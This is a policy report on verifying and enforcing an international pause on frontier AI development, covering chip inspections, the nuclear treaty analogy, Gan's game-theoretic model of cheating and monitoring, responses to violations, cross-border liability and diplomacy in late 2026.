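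Having inspectors review the methods used in every large training run on monitored chips is a particularly good idea. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden machines, but it would have trouble using the algorithm at scale, because inspectors would see an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from. These reviews don't help if the team also has a large hidden cluster. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since they can run both the experiments and the automated AI researchers.

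Other proposed checks are weaker or more troubling. Signed statements from employees that no banned research is under way would cost little but would not stop a competent adversary. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff. Software that records everything a researcher does at work might catch violations, but a repressive government could use the same records against its critics. A vague ban would also give officials a reason to look at almost any computer science research.

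### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Supporters of an AI treaty often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. A comparable agency for chips is at least imaginable, and Baker's 2023 study of nuclear agreements reached a similar conclusion.

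Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are very hard to make. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors would still have only a small number of factories to watch. Taiwan's diplomatic position is awkward, but there is a precedent for inspections there. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

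AI chips resemble nuclear material less once they leave the factory. Chips have many lawful uses, as Brookings pointed out in 2023, so finding them is little evidence of a violation. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of enrichment long afterwards, but a chip carries no comparable trace of the computations it ran last month, so inspectors depend on records made at the time.

Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Stealing uranium also leaves a gap in the inventory, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

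AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that expertise slightly behind the frontier is spreading quickly, that Chinese companies can eventually reproduce the leaders' work, and that better algorithms can improve performance without more chips. This is a strong argument against a treaty that controls only hardware. The draft treaty also restricts research, but research is the hardest thing for inspectors to check.

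The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also need a better record than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they think a single superintelligence could be fatal. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the nuclear treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Many people still count that treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. The AI treaty would have to do better with a technology that is easier to hide. An agreement meant only to slow AI progress could survive an occasional violation.

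Scholars and officials in the early nuclear era often preferred an international monopoly on the dangerous work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, suggests reconsidering this approach for AI. Monitoring would be less invasive under a monopoly, probably because inspectors would only have to check that a country had no large project of its own, not study the details of each permitted one. But countries might have to give up some sovereignty to the body that ran the monopoly. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, non-proliferation or a verification-based system is the most feasible.

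## What would make countries join a pause and keep to it?

Inspectors can work only where a government lets them in, and their findings matter only if someone acts on them. A pause agreement therefore has to give governments a reason to sign and a reason to comply even when they would gain by cheating. It also needs a planned response to countries that break it or never join. A single incentive seldom achieves all of this. For example, a delivery of chips may persuade a government to sign, but it provides no leverage over that government once the chips have arrived.

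### Reasons to sign

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty against superintelligence, think that if the United States and China agreed, they could bring in nearly every other country. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and the coalition could offer them security and access to computing for permitted work. Non-members would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and possibly sanctions. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol similarly stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers.

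Nobody can put that kind of pressure on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI, forgoing useful systems and hurting financial markets. They expect leaders who understand the danger to accept these losses, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be reason enough. A president who thinks the chance is one in a thousand has much less reason to sign, and one who takes the danger seriously may still refuse for fear that the other side will cheat.

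### Gan's model of an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a pause as a game between two countries. One country leads in AI, and the other is six months behind and has less computing power. They agree to pause for 36 months, and each then chooses whether to comply or secretly resume.

Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly while the other waits, the one that cheats gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Without monitoring, both race, because they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies.

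Monitoring changes this, because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets only the racing score of 1.0. If *p* is the chance of timely discovery, a cheat can expect

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

Once *p* reaches about 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is no better than the 2.5 from complying, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

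The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long the victim has to react, which Gan calls the response window. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader minus the time the leader needs to restart. The restart time is zero in the main example. If inspectors would make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one during a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months. Halving the window doubles the discovery rate needed.

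Each country pays 27 × *m* for monitoring, on the same scale as the scores. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible only if

0.383 ÷ *w* ≤ 0.056

which means that the window must be at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. Neither country's models improve, so the follower still looks just as far behind, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

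| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Score for pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing scores 1.0. The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the burden of monitoring enough to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's value. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, so their agreement would have to last 60 months.

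### Which assumptions produce month 18.9?

Gan chose the scores and the monitoring cost for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. So month 18.9 is not a forecast, and the date changes a lot when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, close to the planned end of the pause |
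| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of strategic control in a race, not half | 2.9 |

The argument depends most on growth in computing power, because the window would not shrink without it. The draft treaty would let factories keep making chips, but by Gan's reasoning, a cap on the number of chips would help the agreement last.

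Gan also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as losing. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader keeps to the pause for all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. How quickly the follower can overtake the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

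The threat to restart must also be believable. With the scores above it is, since racing (1.0) beats waiting while the other side advances (0.6). But in Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and its threat is not believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4. This is a problem for supporters of a pause, because the more dangerous they believe a race to be, the less they can rely on the threat of one.

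The standard of deterrence is also low. A government that cheats anyway, through misjudgment or desperation, has a 68% chance of succeeding. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The 10% figure is the relevant one for anyone who thinks that one secret superintelligence could be fatal. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that inspections do not expose military secrets. Relaxing either assumption would probably make agreement harder.

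### Chips in exchange for pacing

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, argues that a country that expects such restrictions to be permanent has little reason to accept a mutual pause. China has few chips but can hope for a breakthrough in training methods that lets it get more out of them. A ban on using AI to improve AI would remove that hope and leave the American advantage in chips in place. On this view, China would do better to refuse and keep trying to catch up. If it feared permanent military inferiority, it might even consider attacking the chip factories in Taiwan.

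The article therefore proposes that China agree to ban recursive self-improvement in exchange for the United States letting it buy chips from the world's suppliers on equal terms. According to the article, Chinese companies might catch up or even take the lead, but any deal would probably require parity. Cold War arms treaties also gave each side roughly equal numbers of weapons. The United States would keep its chip restrictions until China signed, because lifting them is what it has to offer.

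Dario Amodei's September essay proposes both restrictions and an agreement with China, but does not offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for the agreement. The restrictions are export controls, tighter security at American laboratories, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agreement would cover dangerous uses, testing before release and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, with the option of a joint pause if the risks grow too high.

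Gan's simulation supports part of each position. Restrictions do give the leader more time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months, which suggests that Amodei's measures against copying may delay the follower more than chip controls would. But the agreement ends much sooner if the follower expects a smaller share of control, as the last row of the table shows, which agrees with the institute's article. In Gan's model, though, the follower can still gain something from an unequal deal because the pause also protects it from catastrophe. The article largely leaves out that benefit when it calls such a deal strictly worse for China.

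Selling chips to China in return for joining a pause would give it a better reason to sign, but would leave others less time to respond if it cheated. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's original monitoring cost the agreement could not start, and at half that cost it would last about five months. The United States also could not take back chips it had delivered. Selling them in small batches, for use only at inspected sites, would reduce the risk, though China could still expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Sales would also strengthen China's armed forces, which is one reason American politicians would resist them. The offer will be worth less to China as its own chip industry improves.

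China has objected to the restrictions in official documents. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and supports discussing an international governing institution within the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the government published an action plan that emphasises development and wider access to AI. None of these documents or proposals includes an offer to stop training more capable models, so it is unclear whether lifting the restrictions would be enough to get China to pause.

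### How to respond to a violation

The usual proposals run from talks to force. The table puts the mildest first.

| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Clear up a misunderstanding, or arrange an inspection | A government that is cheating can stall |
| Trade sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans | Make cheating expensive | Slow, and costly for the countries that impose them |
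| Chip embargo | Stop the violator's computing power from growing | Leaves it the chips it already has |
| Sabotage or military force | Stop a project within days | Could start a war |

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the United States and China could probably each block a finding against themselves, just as they could veto an inspection.

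Sanctions are likely to be too slow on their own. The UN Security Council imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits nine years later, in 2015. In Gan's example, a country that cheats needs a year at most. An embargo works faster but is most useful against a country that has not yet stockpiled chips. Both still have some value as threats, because a government deciding whether to cheat has to consider living with them for years.

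A country could also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. Without that duty, the notice would offer little protection, since Gan's follower can catch up in less than a year once the pause is under way. But a country that wants to leave to race would probably ignore the duty. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, or keeping the main data centres in third countries.

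### Would force be worse than the danger?

Some supporters of a pause openly accept the use of force to enforce it. The campaign group PauseAI's page *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* suggests that economic sanctions may be enough to enforce a treaty but that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *Time*, arguing that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre even at some risk of nuclear war.

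Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any member with credible evidence that a country was developing superintelligence, or was about to, could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres, even if that country had never signed. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and could not take territory or overthrow the government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues put all this in writing because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one and is harder to misuse.

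The legal basis for using force is doubtful. The draft treaty relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a country may strike first to prevent one, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never accepted it.

The precedents for using force are not very reassuring either. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the countries best able to build superintelligence, do. Force would therefore be most dangerous against the countries whose violations would matter most.

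Critics believe that enforcing a pause could do more harm than the AI it prevents. In 2023, Nora Belrose roughly estimated that the risk of tyranny from a successful global pause was many times the risk of extinction from misaligned AI. A similar comparison applies to a single strike that has a 50% chance of ending an AI project and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the two disasters would be equally bad, the strike reduces the total danger only if the project has more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and a single project would usually carry less risk. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than nuclear war could accept a strike even if the project were much less likely to cause catastrophe. Most of the disagreement about force comes from differences in these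 estimates, which no experiment can settle.

PauseAI admits that an international pause without proper enforcement might be worse than no pause, because a less cooperative country could reach dangerous AI first. It expects Western control of the chip supply to keep chips away from such countries, but the smuggling that Jensen Huang described to the Senate suggests that this control is incomplete.

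### Who pays when the harm crosses a border?

Sanctions and air strikes do not compensate victims. Suppose the hospitals in the Aldmoor example win their case in the courts of their own country, B. Aldmoor has no assets in B, so the hospitals have to ask the courts of Aldmoor's home country, A, to enforce the judgment. No worldwide treaty requires A to enforce it.

The closest thing to a global treaty on enforcing foreign court judgments is the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019. The European Union and Britain apply it, but the United States has signed without ratifying it and China has not joined. The convention would probably not help the hospitals even if both countries were members. For claims between strangers, it generally covers only death, injury and damage to physical property, and the act that caused the harm must have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. Aldmoor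 acted in A, and the hospitals' losses were mostly financial. Courts may also refuse to enforce punitive damages under the convention, so Gabriel Weil's method of charging companies for uninsurable risks would work poorly across borders.

Courts in the United States and China sometimes enforce each other's judgments under their own laws. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against Robinson, an American helicopter maker, over a crash in China. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment. But courts can refuse on public policy grounds, and they might be tempted to if a foreign judgment threatened to bankrupt one of their country's leading AI companies. Victims have better prospects against a developer with offices or customers in their country, because a local court can seize what the developer owns there.

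If a government built the model, the people it harms may not get a trial. Countries are generally immune from suits in foreign courts. US law makes an exception for some wrongs committed in the United States, but in 2017 an appeals court dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia had spied on his computer, because part of the wrong had happened abroad. Most lawsuits over hacking by a foreign government's AI would face the same obstacle.

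A treaty could make the host country pay instead. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches a satellite is liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would make country A pay the $3.7 billion that Aldmoor could not, which would give A a strong reason to look for secret training runs. Victims would still have to prove where the model came from, which could be hard. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it disclosed the breach. Open-ended liability would also make some governments less willing to sign.

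### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

AI was high on the agenda when world leaders met at the United Nations in September 2026, and Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two UN bodies that could support an agreement, both of which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. One is a scientific panel meant to give governments shared evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries.

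Neither body can order anyone to stop. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the companies' calls for slower development were unlikely to change anything significant at the UN in the short run. The next chance to strengthen the two bodies comes in 2027 or 2028, although any country can propose a resolution sooner. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested that the UN focus on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. A pause would need that information, and countries could start collecting it without agreeing on any limit.

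The United States was the main obstacle to anything stronger. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported on September 1 that Washington would press members of the G20, a group of major economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Later that month, President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's.

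Yet Trump and Xi agreed in late September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This resembles an early stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, in which the two governments open secure lines between their AI officials. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on November 19, at their third summit of the year, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically, and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic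 meeting in China* (2026), which suggests that rivals can still make deals about a shared danger.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered in September to use it to broker a global agreement, presenting the country as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On November 30 he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

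- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but none of the four guardrails limits training or sets a pace for development. The first would rule out a lot if governments took it literally, because nobody can yet guarantee that a frontier model will do what people want. The announcement does not mention penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, which would at least give governments a text to discuss.

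Burnham's government wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, Britain will have neither. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to join.
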